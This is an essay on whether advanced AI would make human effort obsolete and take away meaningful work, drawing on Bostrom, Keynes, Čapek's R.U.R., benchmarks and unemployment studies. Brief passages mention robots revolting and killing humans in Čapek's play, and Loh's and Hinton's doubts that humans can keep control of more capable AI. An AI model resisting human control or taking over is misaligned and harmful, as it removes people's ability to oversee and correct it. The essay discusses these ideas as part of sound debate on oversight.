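# Human obsolescence and the loss of meaningful work and purpose as costs of advanced AI

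## The argument and its terms

In discussions of artificial intelligence, human obsolescence means that machines do every useful thing better than people can, so human effort no longer makes a practical difference. Most fears about it concern poverty, tyranny or death. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, might cure diseases and end poverty without any of those fears coming true. A separate question is whether the loss of purpose could still outweigh those benefits.

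In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) calls a world of this kind "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody there needs human effort for any practical end. The obsolescence argument, which holds that people would lose by reaching such a world, has four premises.

1. A superintelligence would make human effort unnecessary.
2. Some important goods in human life depend on effort being necessary.
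3. Nothing else available to people would fully replace those goods.
4. Their loss outweighs the benefits of the system, or at least counts against building it.

The first premise has weaker and stronger versions. AI might take people's jobs but leave them practical reasons to cook, study and exercise, or it might remove most of those reasons too.

Someone can accept only the first three premises. If effort stops being necessary, the goods that depend on its necessity disappear, and if nothing fully replaces them, people end up with less of something important, however much they gain elsewhere. That loss is real, but it doesn't show that building the system would be a mistake, just as the pain of an operation doesn't show that the patient should have refused it. That conclusion also requires the fourth premise, the only one that compares the loss with anything.

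Replacing a good is different from compensating for its loss. A man who leaves an office job and finds companionship in a choir has replaced the companionship he had at work. If he finds none but recovers his health, he has been compensated, perhaps amply, but still lacks companionship. Harvey Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* gives an example of compensation from the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have words for every stage of a chestnut's preparation and a name for each hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. The young don't speak the dialects, and they drive to the pastures too fast to name the places on the way. Nothing has replaced the dialects, but even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

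Lederman, a philosopher who admits to fits of dread about automation, thinks people could reasonably grieve the end of necessary work, but that the world would still be better overall. He opposes what he calls hardline pessimists, who believe that no other good could make up for the loss.

In its milder form, the fourth premise is that the loss at least counts against building the system. Lederman gives a reason to hesitate over even this, although losses generally count against whatever causes them. He finds a strange narcissism in regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. A surgeon may miss surgery after the last tumour is cured, but that seems a poor reason for anyone to have tumours. A defender of the argument can answer that she wants tumours cured, but by human beings and at a human pace. She then has to explain why patients should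 wait longer for a cure so that surgeons can keep their purpose.

### Safe AI, fairly shared

The argument concerns a future in which AI is safe and its gains reach everyone. Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use it well. Lederman supposes much the same. A reader of his essay objected that food, shelter and safety from violence were likelier worries than meaning. Lederman agreed that distribution was the more important practical problem, but replied that he had set it aside to ask whether people's lives would really be good in the best case.

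The assumption sets aside three related complaints, about lost income, lost political power and extinction. A taxi driver with a generous share of the proceeds from AI can pay the rent and may still miss having passengers who need to get somewhere. People who can no longer bargain by withholding their labour might keep an equal say through fair institutions and still have nothing useful to do. Extinction would end every human good, whereas the obsolescence argument concerns people who live on in comfort.

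One can reason about this future without thinking it likely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or higher. The argument assumes a best case in which people survive and have money and power, so if something still seems to be missing, it must be something else.

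### What the words mean

The second premise depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, and final value if it is good for its own sake. A bus ride to a friend's house is worth taking for the visit, while the friendship is worth having even apart from anything it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a series of "why?" questions. Helping someone in need is good because it meets the need, and meeting the need is good, perhaps, because it pleases the person helped. Eventually the answers reach something that is good for its own sake.

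The argument is strongest if necessary effort has final value, meaning that it is good in itself. If work were good only for what it produces, people would lose nothing when a machine produced the same things. Work has other benefits, such as company and a daily routine, but other activities might supply those. Lederman calls work that meets other people's significant needs and wants "service", and holds that it has final value.

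Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Keeping them separate explains how something good for its own sake can stop being good because of what a machine can do. A nurse's care for a patient can be good as an end and still owe its goodness partly to something outside it, the patient's need of her. If the patient no longer needs her, that value is lost, even if she does exactly the same things as before.

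One way to test whether someone thinks necessary work has final value is to imagine two towns whose residents are equally healthy, well fed and content. Residents of the first town do the work that keeps one another that way, while machines do all of it in the second. Anyone who prefers the first town thinks necessary work does have final value, provided the preference doesn't rest on a suspicion that the machines will break down. The test doesn't show how much health to give up for such work, which matters because a superintelligence would presumably make the second town healthier.

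"Work" is a broader term than "job". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* defines it as a deliberate attempt to produce goods that others can enjoy or consume, which includes driving a taxi, volunteering at a food bank and caring for a sick child. Leisure, by contrast, yields a value that people can only make for themselves, so neither another person nor a machine can sunbathe for you. Some writers use "work" more narrowly. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, uses it to mean paid employment, so his conclusions about losing work don't automatically extend to volunteering or parenting.

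Some philosophers treat necessity as a defining feature of work. On that usage, a post-instrumental world would contain no work, but only because of how the word was defined. It is clearer to use a separate term, needed work, for paid or unpaid work that meets a need which would otherwise go unmet or be met less well. A plumber who mends a burst pipe in a village with no other plumber does needed work. If a robot were available to mend it faster and better, she would still be working, and perhaps still earning, but her work would no longer be needed.

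Work is meaningful when it gives a person reasons to value it beyond the pay. A baker may value her growing skill, her colleagues, or her customers, while a toll collector will probably find less to value. Philosophers disagree about whether this meaning lies in how the worker feels, in what the work is like, or in both. If feeling is enough, the baker's work keeps its meaning as long as she enjoys it, even if a machine bakes better than she does. If the work must really contribute something, it could lose part of its meaning without her noticing.

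A purpose is an aim that a person has reason to pursue and that organises her activity. A woman studying at night to qualify as a nurse, for example, plans her evenings and her spending around that aim. Meaning in life is broader. It is what makes a life significant or worthwhile, as distinct from pleasant or morally good. Months spent nursing a dying father may be miserable but meaningful, and becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making the dancer morally better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), most analytic philosophers treat meaning as something that is valuable for its own sake and comes in degrees.

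Meaning and happiness are different, so evidence about one doesn't settle questions about the other. One reader who replied to Lederman, a man four years into retirement, goes to films, plays video games and doesn't look for meaning in his life. He reports that he is happy, although people told him he wouldn't be. His case counts against the idea that people without work must be miserable, but the obsolescence argument is about whether his life has lost something even if he is happy.

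### Čapek's engineers and Keynes's grandchildren

The dispute is older than computers. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which gave the word "robot" its modern use, presents both sides within a few lines. The managers of a robot factory boast to a visitor that a robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run and that bread has fallen to two cents a pound. Alquist, the head of the building department, remarks that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin, who runs the factory, agrees, and promises that within ten years goods will be practically free, poverty will be over, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist objects: "There was something good in service and something great in humility."

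Domin answers, "Perhaps, but we cannot reckon with what is lost". He declines to weigh the loss against the gains, though he neither denies that toil had some virtue in it nor argues that the gains are larger. A moment later the managers go off to cook lunch, because robots have no sense of taste and cook badly, so a little human work is still needed even in this factory.

The rest of the play supports Alquist less than it seems to. Ten years on, governments have made soldiers of the robots, women have stopped bearing children, and the robots rise and kill everyone but Alquist. The assumption of safe AI rules out the war and the revolt. The failing birth rate is more relevant, since one of the scientists connects it with people "becoming superfluous", but he admits that he can't explain it. He also describes how the universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments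 want larger armies, and nobody dares propose stopping altogether because it is convenient to have the work done. Domin, besieged and about to die, still defends the project because work and life were too hard. Alquist replies that the shareholders only wanted dividends, but never answers Domin's point.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which takes growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he thought people would by then have solved, or nearly solved, what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. But he believed that evolution had fitted human impulses and instincts to that struggle, so once it was over "mankind will be deprived of its traditional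 purpose".

Keynes dreaded the prospect of a world in which nobody had to work. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and pointed to the wives of the well-to-do, whose wealth had relieved them of their traditional tasks and who could find nothing better to do, and to rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously" at leisure. This evidence is thin, because he was generalising from impressions of people who were idle while nearly everyone else worked. People might treat idleness differently if nobody had to work. Keynes half expected this himself. He thought a fifteen-hour week would satisfy the old craving for work for a while, and that later generations would learn to enjoy things directly, without always working for some remote result.

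Keynes saw the loss as mainly one of habit, which can change. Scripter defends a modern version of the worry with similar limits. He argues that the activities that give a person's life meaning grow out of that person's history, so a middle-aged worker who loses a trade may be unable to make up the loss even if other sources of meaning are plentiful. This supports the third premise for people caught in the transition, but much less for those born afterwards, whom Lederman expects to manage well.

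Keynes also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself, so the comfortable grandchildren he imagined could still be useful to people poorer than they were. A superintelligence would remove that role, because in a post-instrumental world there would be no such people, or machines would help them better.

The loss of meaningful work was a distant worry as long as machines took the jobs people liked least. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. With 2023 estimates, which take language models into account, that pattern weakens or reverses, and the exposed occupations include teaching and therapy. Exposed jobs will not necessarily be replaced, but by 2026 people who love their work, including mathematicians,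 were facing the possibility of this loss.

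## When human effort would stop being needed

The first premise of the obsolescence argument is that a superintelligence would make human effort unnecessary. "Obsolete" can mean four things here, and only the most extreme amounts to the full loss the argument describes.

The mildest case is losing a job. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks people are too quick to see joblessness as failure, since nobody thinks that of pensioners or of children who don't have to work. A person is outperformed when a machine does her task better than she does, whether or not she keeps the job. People are unneeded for production if the economy could supply the same goods and services just as well with everyone staying at home. They are unneeded for anything practical if even the effort they make for themselves, such as keeping fit or learning Spanish, is pointless.

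People often keep their jobs even when machines outperform them. Computers can beat humans at e-sports, yet audiences still pay to watch human players, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* gives a forecast of nearly $11 billion in annual revenue by 2032. Even widely expected job losses may not happen. In Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs*, Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School recalls that people were discussing whether to stop training radiologists in 2017 to 2019. He says radiologists are as busy as ever, partly because imaging has become cheaper. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) expects all his colleagues to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up with AI, but judging by his title, he still expects them to be needed. People could also keep their jobs after they stop being needed, for example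 if a government banned the machines that would replace bus drivers.

### The comparative advantage reply

Economists usually argue that people could still have something to sell even if machines were better at everything, because what people can sell depends on what they and the machines each give up by doing one task rather than another.

Suppose that, ignoring the cost of ingredients and kitchen robots, $1 of computing lets an AI system make 50 meals or draft 100 contracts. In an hour, a person can make 2 meals or draft a tenth of a contract. Each meal the AI makes uses computing that could have drafted two contracts. In the time the person takes to make a meal, she could have drafted only a twentieth of a contract. She is worse at both tasks, but she gives up less to make a meal, so economists would say she has a comparative advantage in cooking. If she cooks two meals, she frees enough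 computing for four more contracts. As long as computing is limited, people get more of what they want if she works.

But the AI makes a meal for $1 ÷ 50, or 2 cents, so nobody will pay her more than 2 cents for an identical one. At 2 meals an hour, she earns at most 4 cents an hour.

That isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because her 4 cents will buy two machine-made meals. But she will struggle to afford things that computing doesn't make cheap, such as land. If her rent is $10 a day, she has to cook for 250 hours to pay for one day. If she gets a fair share of the gains from AI, she won't lose her home, but she will be living on that share rather than on her cooking.

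Her wage also depends on how scarce computing is. If demand for contracts raised the price of the same amount of computing from $1 to $5, a meal would cost 10 cents and she could earn 20 cents an hour. She could earn $15 an hour only if the price reached $375. If engineers instead improved the system until $1 of computing made 500 meals, her wage would fall to less than half a cent. Someone also has to give her a kitchen, check her food and handle her pay, and if that costs more than her work is worth, nobody will hire her at any wage. Bayesian Investor describes this process as ending when robots cost less than feeding a human worker.

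The economist Betsey Stevenson argues in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that people go on doing work a machine could do wherever their labour is cheaper. She takes her example from the parody newspaper *The Onion*, in which a 22-year-old factory worker fears that the day a robot replaces him "is never coming". His employer keeps him because he is cheap, and few people would mourn the loss of that kind of usefulness.

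The cook is in a similar position. If she stays home, her customers still eat, and the world loses 4 cents' worth of computing for each hour she would have worked, so her cooking is barely needed. The reply is correct that people who are outperformed can still be useful for production, but their usefulness can shrink until it gives them neither a living nor much sense that anyone relies on them.

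Another reply is that human wants are unlimited, so there will always be more work to do. Bostrom accepts that wants are unlimited. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he imagines two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first will want a longer one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. But neither needs human shipbuilders if machines build better yachts for less. Bostrom expects close to full unemployment if AI succeeds, with some exceptions.

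Wages may be a poor guide to how near that point is. Bostrom finds it unclear whether automating most, but not all, human labour would raise or lower them. A restaurant whose machines did everything except taste the food could serve far more meals, so it would need more tasters and might pay them well, unless all the former cooks competed for those jobs. Once a machine could taste, the tasters' pay would fall to the cost of the machine. Experts on AI and labour disagree along similar lines, according to a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Some expect the wealth that AI creates to increase demand for work centred on people, while others worry that AI will take over whole tasks.

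### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for a world in which machines do all paid work better, faster and more cheaply than people. People there have no jobs, but they still have practical reasons to do things. A woman who no longer works still has to exercise to keep her heart healthy and study to be able to read Russian.

In what Bostrom calls "deep redundancy", people would no longer have practical reasons even to exercise or shop for themselves. He imagines nanobots, microscopic machines that condition people's bodies while they sleep. A woman who runs could still go out because she likes the cold air, but her heart would be just as healthy if she stayed in bed. She would also have less reason to shop if a system knew her taste well enough to choose better presents and coats than she would. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* explains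 Bostrom's view that many activities people consider valuable in themselves owe much of their value to being useful, and lose their appeal when they no longer are. Shopping would keep more of its appeal for someone who loves browsing in antique shops than for someone who only wants to buy a chair.

People would probably still need to learn things for themselves after machines could do most jobs. To put Russian directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read the state of billions or even trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging the person's other knowledge or personality. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom called this a task for mature superintelligence and said that until then, the best way to change what is in your head is still to read, think and talk. Everyone could therefore still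 have a practical reason to study long after the last jobs had gone.

Several reviewers find deep redundancy too speculative. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book in 2024, thinks many readers will give low priority to the question of purpose in a world of nanobots and brain editing. Bostrom answers that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases help to separate the things people value, much as a particle accelerator breaks matter into its parts. Hammerton thinks both answers are good but complains that the book never returns to them. According to an article in The Independent, such a world could be anywhere from years to millennia away.

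The writer Calum Chace doubts that the world could ever run out of problems, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. He may well be right, but new problems would keep people useful only if they could solve them better than machines can, or at least help. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control for long in a world of far more capable beings. This gives reason to doubt the best case that the obsolescence argument assumes, but not to doubt that human effort would be unnecessary in that case.

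The objections about timing limit what the argument can support. If machines could take over paid work within decades but deep redundancy is a thousand years off, then people deciding about AI now are mainly risking the goods that depend on being useful to others through work. Activities such as a morning run would still serve a practical purpose long after that work was gone.

### What might stay human

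Some customers want a human to provide a service, however well a machine could do it. In his conversation with Bi, Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians. Customers' reasons can differ, though. Chace reports Bostrom's suggestion that some jobs would survive because customers want someone conscious, or because the job calls for someone with moral status, meaning someone whose interests matter morally. Conscious machines could take over both kinds of job. A patient who wants a therapist capable of feeling sadness might be content with a machine that felt it, but a believer who thinks that only a human priest can absolve her would not accept even a conscious machine.

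A preference for humans because they are human could survive even deep redundancy, since no improvement in machines can satisfy it. But the preference could fade. Bostrom wonders whether those who grow up with AI companions will regard their elders' insistence on real people as a hang-up. Even if the preference lasts, it might not provide work for many people, since millions can watch the same few e-sports players.

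Consent also has to come from a particular person. A system might perfectly predict that a patient will agree to an operation, but she hasn't agreed until she says so. Likewise, a citizen's vote counts as hers even if a machine would have judged the candidates better. Voters would have real questions to decide. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the protections of utopia, where a climber who fell could really die. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* asks what should happen if the climber lies dying in a crevasse and begs for rescue, and whether the law should allow zones in which nobody would come. Better technology can't settle these questions, because people have to decide what they are willing to permit.

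Consent and political choice would therefore still need people under deep redundancy, because they depend on a person's authority rather than her skill. But people could keep the final say over everything and still have almost nothing to do, because these decisions may take little time. Agreeing to an operation takes a minute, and a voter with an excellent AI adviser might need little longer.

Personal relationships would survive in part. In a deeply redundant world, friends would no longer need one another for advice or lifts to the airport, but they could still want one another's company. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, told Bostrom about a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who can't say the same of all her friends. AI has outperformed those other friends as confidants, but it hasn't necessarily replaced them as friends.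 Bostrom thinks that continuing a relationship between two particular people has a value that a superior substitute would lack, even if nobody noticed the switch.

The mathematician Po-Shen Loh thinks much more human work will remain. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) predicts a shortage of people to steer AI. He starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish and the observation that no species has ever given up control over its own future to a far less capable one. So if people let AI systems take charge, they shouldn't expect to get control back. Older software followed instructions that programmers wrote, but nobody can tell what a modern AI system will decide by reading its code. Loh concludes that every important point of control, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in charge. He thinks there are far more of these points than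 people to staff them, so AI developers will have to slow to a pace that people can oversee, or disasters will force them to.

This would be skilled work that people needed, and there would be plenty of it. But Loh's reasoning applies only if AI is dangerous to leave alone, and the obsolescence argument is about AI that is safe. If a water company knows that its AI system is reliable, the engineer who watches it contributes very little. Loh could reply that people can't know this without checking for themselves, and that a second AI used to check the first would need watching too. That is a good reply until the engineer no longer understands what she is approving, at which point her approval makes nobody safer.

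Loh quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who could think of only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. If such control is that rare, people have reason to keep control of AI, as Loh proposes, but also reason to doubt that they can keep it for long.

So people would need to steer AI for as long as it was powerful but not fully trustworthy, which could be a long time. In a world of deep redundancy, where the machines are trustworthy and check themselves better than people can, the only steering left would be deciding what the machines should aim at, which is again a political choice and doesn't require an expert at every waterworks.

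### Where things stood in late 2026

In 2026 people were still far from redundant in either of Bostrom's senses, but AI was improving quickly at tasks that people do for pay. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

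The rise is impressive because the index measures whether a machine can match a professional on a whole project rather than on an exam question. But the index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely, so it doesn't measure whether machines can do nursing or plumbing. Even the best model's work was worse than the professional's on nearly three fifths of the projects, so a client would still have needed someone to check it and often to redo it.

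*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. Epoch didn't rely on ordinary benchmarks because many compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people, or include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. It graded the models' work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

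A month later, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Both results can be true because models earn credit for the parts of a job they do well, while an employer needs the whole job done. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. These results are strong evidence about one small research organisation, where most work happens on a computer, but much weaker evidence about other workplaces.

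*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, AI agents completed without help 46% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they leave out any hard problems researchers kept for themselves. If researchers start delegating harder problems, the success rate may fall even as the agents improve.

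These measures may soon become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. But even a score of 100% on all three would show only that AI matches or outperforms people at these kinds of work, not that the economy could do without people, let alone that nobody has a practical reason to exercise. Ethan Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He adds that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

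People at OpenAI still do some of the steering that Loh has in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that its staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also wrote that it was making strong progress towards having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that this researcher would work under human supervision.

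## What people get from work besides money

If machines took over paid work and everyone still received a good income, people would lose whatever else their jobs had given them. Gheaus and Herzog (2016), in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four of these goods: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. Excellence means developing a skill and making something good with it. Social contribution means doing something useful for others. Community is the experience of doing things with people who are more or less one's equals, and recognition is other people's esteem.

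A job can provide one of the nonfinancial benefits of work without the others. Gheaus and Herzog describe a gravedigger who works alone, gets no recognition and doesn't feel she excels at anything, but who can see that society needs her work. Workers who make cheap ornaments together contribute little to anyone but may enjoy one another's company. If machines took over both jobs, the gravedigger would lose her way of contributing to society, while the ornament makers would mostly lose the company of their coworkers.

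The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought employment also benefits people in ways nobody intends. A factory owner wants cloth and a weaver wants wages, but the job also structures the weaver's day, brings her into contact with people outside her family, involves her in aims she couldn't achieve alone, gives her a standing in society and keeps her active. Contact, shared aims and standing roughly match community, contribution and recognition. The other two, a structured day and regular activity, depend least on whether the work is useful, since even digging holes and refilling them from nine to five would provide both.

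Gheaus and Herzog connect these goods with paid work mainly because jobs take up so much of people's time. Money can't buy excellence or community, and someone who works full time and looks after children has few hours left to become good at the cello. They accept that it would matter much less whether jobs supplied these goods if people worked much shorter hours or received a basic income. A world without jobs would take away the workplace but also free up those hours, so people could find excellence and community in orchestras and football clubs instead.

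Contribution is harder than the other goods to get outside work. A volunteer who serves meals that a robot could serve isn't meeting a need that would otherwise go unmet. *Good Work*, a philosophical article on the value of caring about one's social contribution, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating this good. It argues that most people will want work, and the self-realisation they find in it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, people who can no longer contribute could lose the other goods too. A joiner with every tool and plenty of time might care less about making excellent chairs once nobody needed one from her.

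### Danaher's case against work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that they should welcome its end. He defines work as what people do for pay or in the hope of pay, so bringing up a child doesn't count.

Danaher has several complaints about work. Employers can use their power over workers arbitrarily, sometimes even outside working hours. Contracting and gig work are replacing secure jobs, and a few people take a very large share of the rewards. People also spend their free time commuting, training and worrying about work. Finally, many people don't like their work. In surveys by the polling company Gallup, only a small minority of the world's employees count as engaged with their jobs.

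Gheaus and Herzog would agree with much of this. Their own list of the bads of work includes damage to health, lack of free time, domination by superiors, and jobs so dull that they develop no skill. But they hope to improve jobs through regulation or workplace democracy. Danaher doubts that reform would achieve much, because competition perpetuates these problems. A worker who stops answering email at night may lose a promotion to one who keeps answering, even if both would prefer to stop.

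People's dislike of their jobs is limited evidence that work is bad for them. Gallup sets a demanding standard for engagement, and an employee can fall short of it while being much better off with her job than without it. Finding out whether work is bad for her would require comparing her life with the one she would have if she didn't work. Danaher wants to compare it with life in a society where nobody has to work, but researchers can only observe people without jobs in societies where most others have jobs or want them.

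### Losing a job

The best-known study of such people comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) described the village's 478 families, about three quarters of which had no member in work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men who filled in a record of their day found very little to write down.

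The women still had homes to run, and the researchers remarked that they had lost their pay but not really their work. This suggests that necessary work at home can provide some of what a job does. But one woman from the village, quoted in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022), longed to return to the factory. She missed the wages, but she also felt that someone shut up alone at home "isn't really alive".

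The Marienthal study covered one very poor village and had no comparison group. Later researchers used panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, to compare people's life satisfaction before and after they lost their jobs. This matters because unhappy people might be more likely to become unemployed. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed German men through the 1980s and found that losing a job lowered their life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. Clark, Flèche and colleagues (2018), in *The Origins of Happiness*, estimated that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by roughly 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

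The harm can also outlast the unemployment. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany and found that those who became unemployed did not, on average, fully regain their former satisfaction even after finding new work. Since a new job should restore what people get from work, something else must be part of the harm, perhaps lasting insecurity or a damaged view of oneself.

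People seem to need surprisingly little work to avoid most of the harm of unemployment. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone*, analysed a British panel of about 71,000 people of working age. When people without jobs started working up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. For life satisfaction, women needed around twenty hours a week to gain as much as men did from eight.

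Working one day a week gives a person little time to master a craft and leaves the other six days as unstructured as before. But it lets her say that she has a job, and it may give her some company. Recognition and social contact therefore seem to explain this result better than excellence or time structure. The finding also suggests that an economy that still needed a little human labour could preserve a good deal of these benefits by dividing it among many people.

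### Experiments with work and cash

People who lose their jobs usually lose money too, and statistical adjustments for income are imperfect. Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment to separate work from pay in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, where refugees can't legally take formal jobs. Only 11% of the 745 people in the sample had worked in the previous month, and the sample averaged eight waking hours a day of leisure, often spent napping or sitting idle.

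For two months, the researchers gave one randomly chosen group a part-time job. About three days a week, the workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day and tallied what their neighbours were doing. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the experiment, reports that the job paid an average of 450 taka a week, or about $5.30. Another group received the same amount just for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for doing so.

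The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar things into one index. A part-time job counting neighbours raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers. This is a large effect, close to the 0.26 difference in depression between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who hadn't.

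The workers also seemed to know that the job was good for them. At the end, 69% were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77% (just over half of all the workers) would do so even if it meant giving up an easier activity that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had saved at the start.

Job prospects were probably not the main reason the employed refugees' wellbeing improved, since a certificate they could show to future employers made no difference to it. Hussam and colleagues couldn't rule out, though, that the refugees were hoping for more paid work later. They found little sign that company on the job or the work's usefulness to the camp mattered. Employed refugees did come to think of themselves as more valuable to their families, which was the clearest clue to why they benefited. Defenders of the obsolescence argument can still say that people benefit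 from work because it lets them contribute, as long as they mean contributing to a household rather than to society at large.

*The favourable impact of livelihood opportunities for vulnerable Rohingya refugees* (Lane and Kelley, 2024) reports on a larger experiment in the camps, with 2,513 married couples over six weeks. The researchers randomly offered either the husband or the wife a similar surveying job, the same money without the work, or the same work without the pay, and compared them with couples who got none of these. Paid work improved wellbeing. Unpaid work reduced idle time but had no psychosocial benefit.

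This is a problem for the view that employment helps mainly by filling people's days. The unpaid workers walked the same rounds for the same reason as the paid workers. They got the activity Jahoda described and a more structured day, and they contributed as much to the camp, but they earned nothing. The cash group received money without earning it. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from earning, which combines effort with something a poor family badly needs. That fits the earlier finding about feeling valuable at home, but the workers' willingness to continue without pay is then harder to explain. Perhaps people value unpaid work only after two months of paid work, or perhaps they hoped that staying on would lead to more wages.

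The benefits were also about half as large as in the earlier experiment. *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 0.112 standard deviations for employed men and 0.088 for employed women. Men clearly gained more from work than from cash. Women gained four times as much from work as from cash, but the International Growth Centre's *Impact of employment on wellbeing* notes that this difference could be due to chance.

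Wives of employed men gained 0.104 standard deviations, about as much as their husbands, and reported a stronger sense of purpose. Husbands of employed women gained nothing. Hsu and colleagues think that a husband's job let his wife take on the homemaker role that people around her expected. They also found less domestic violence in those homes. Since the wives hadn't done the work themselves, their stronger sense of purpose seems to have come partly from living in a household that matched local ideas of what a household should be.

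In 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a guaranteed job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The municipality includes the old factory village of Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry and childcare. They could also propose their own projects, such as a bike trail or a workshop for restoring furniture. Nobody who finished the training turned down a job, though there was no penalty for doing so.

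Researchers surveyed both groups while the early group was working and the late group was still waiting. On a scale of 0 to 1 that combines Jahoda's benefits of work with freedom from financial strain, the early group scored 0.108 higher. The financial part improved most, by 0.199, as expected given that average monthly income rose from 888 to 1,280 euros. The other five parts differed by about 0.09 on average. Most of that difference came from recognition and activity, while the gains in time structure, shared purpose and social contact were too small to distinguish from chance.

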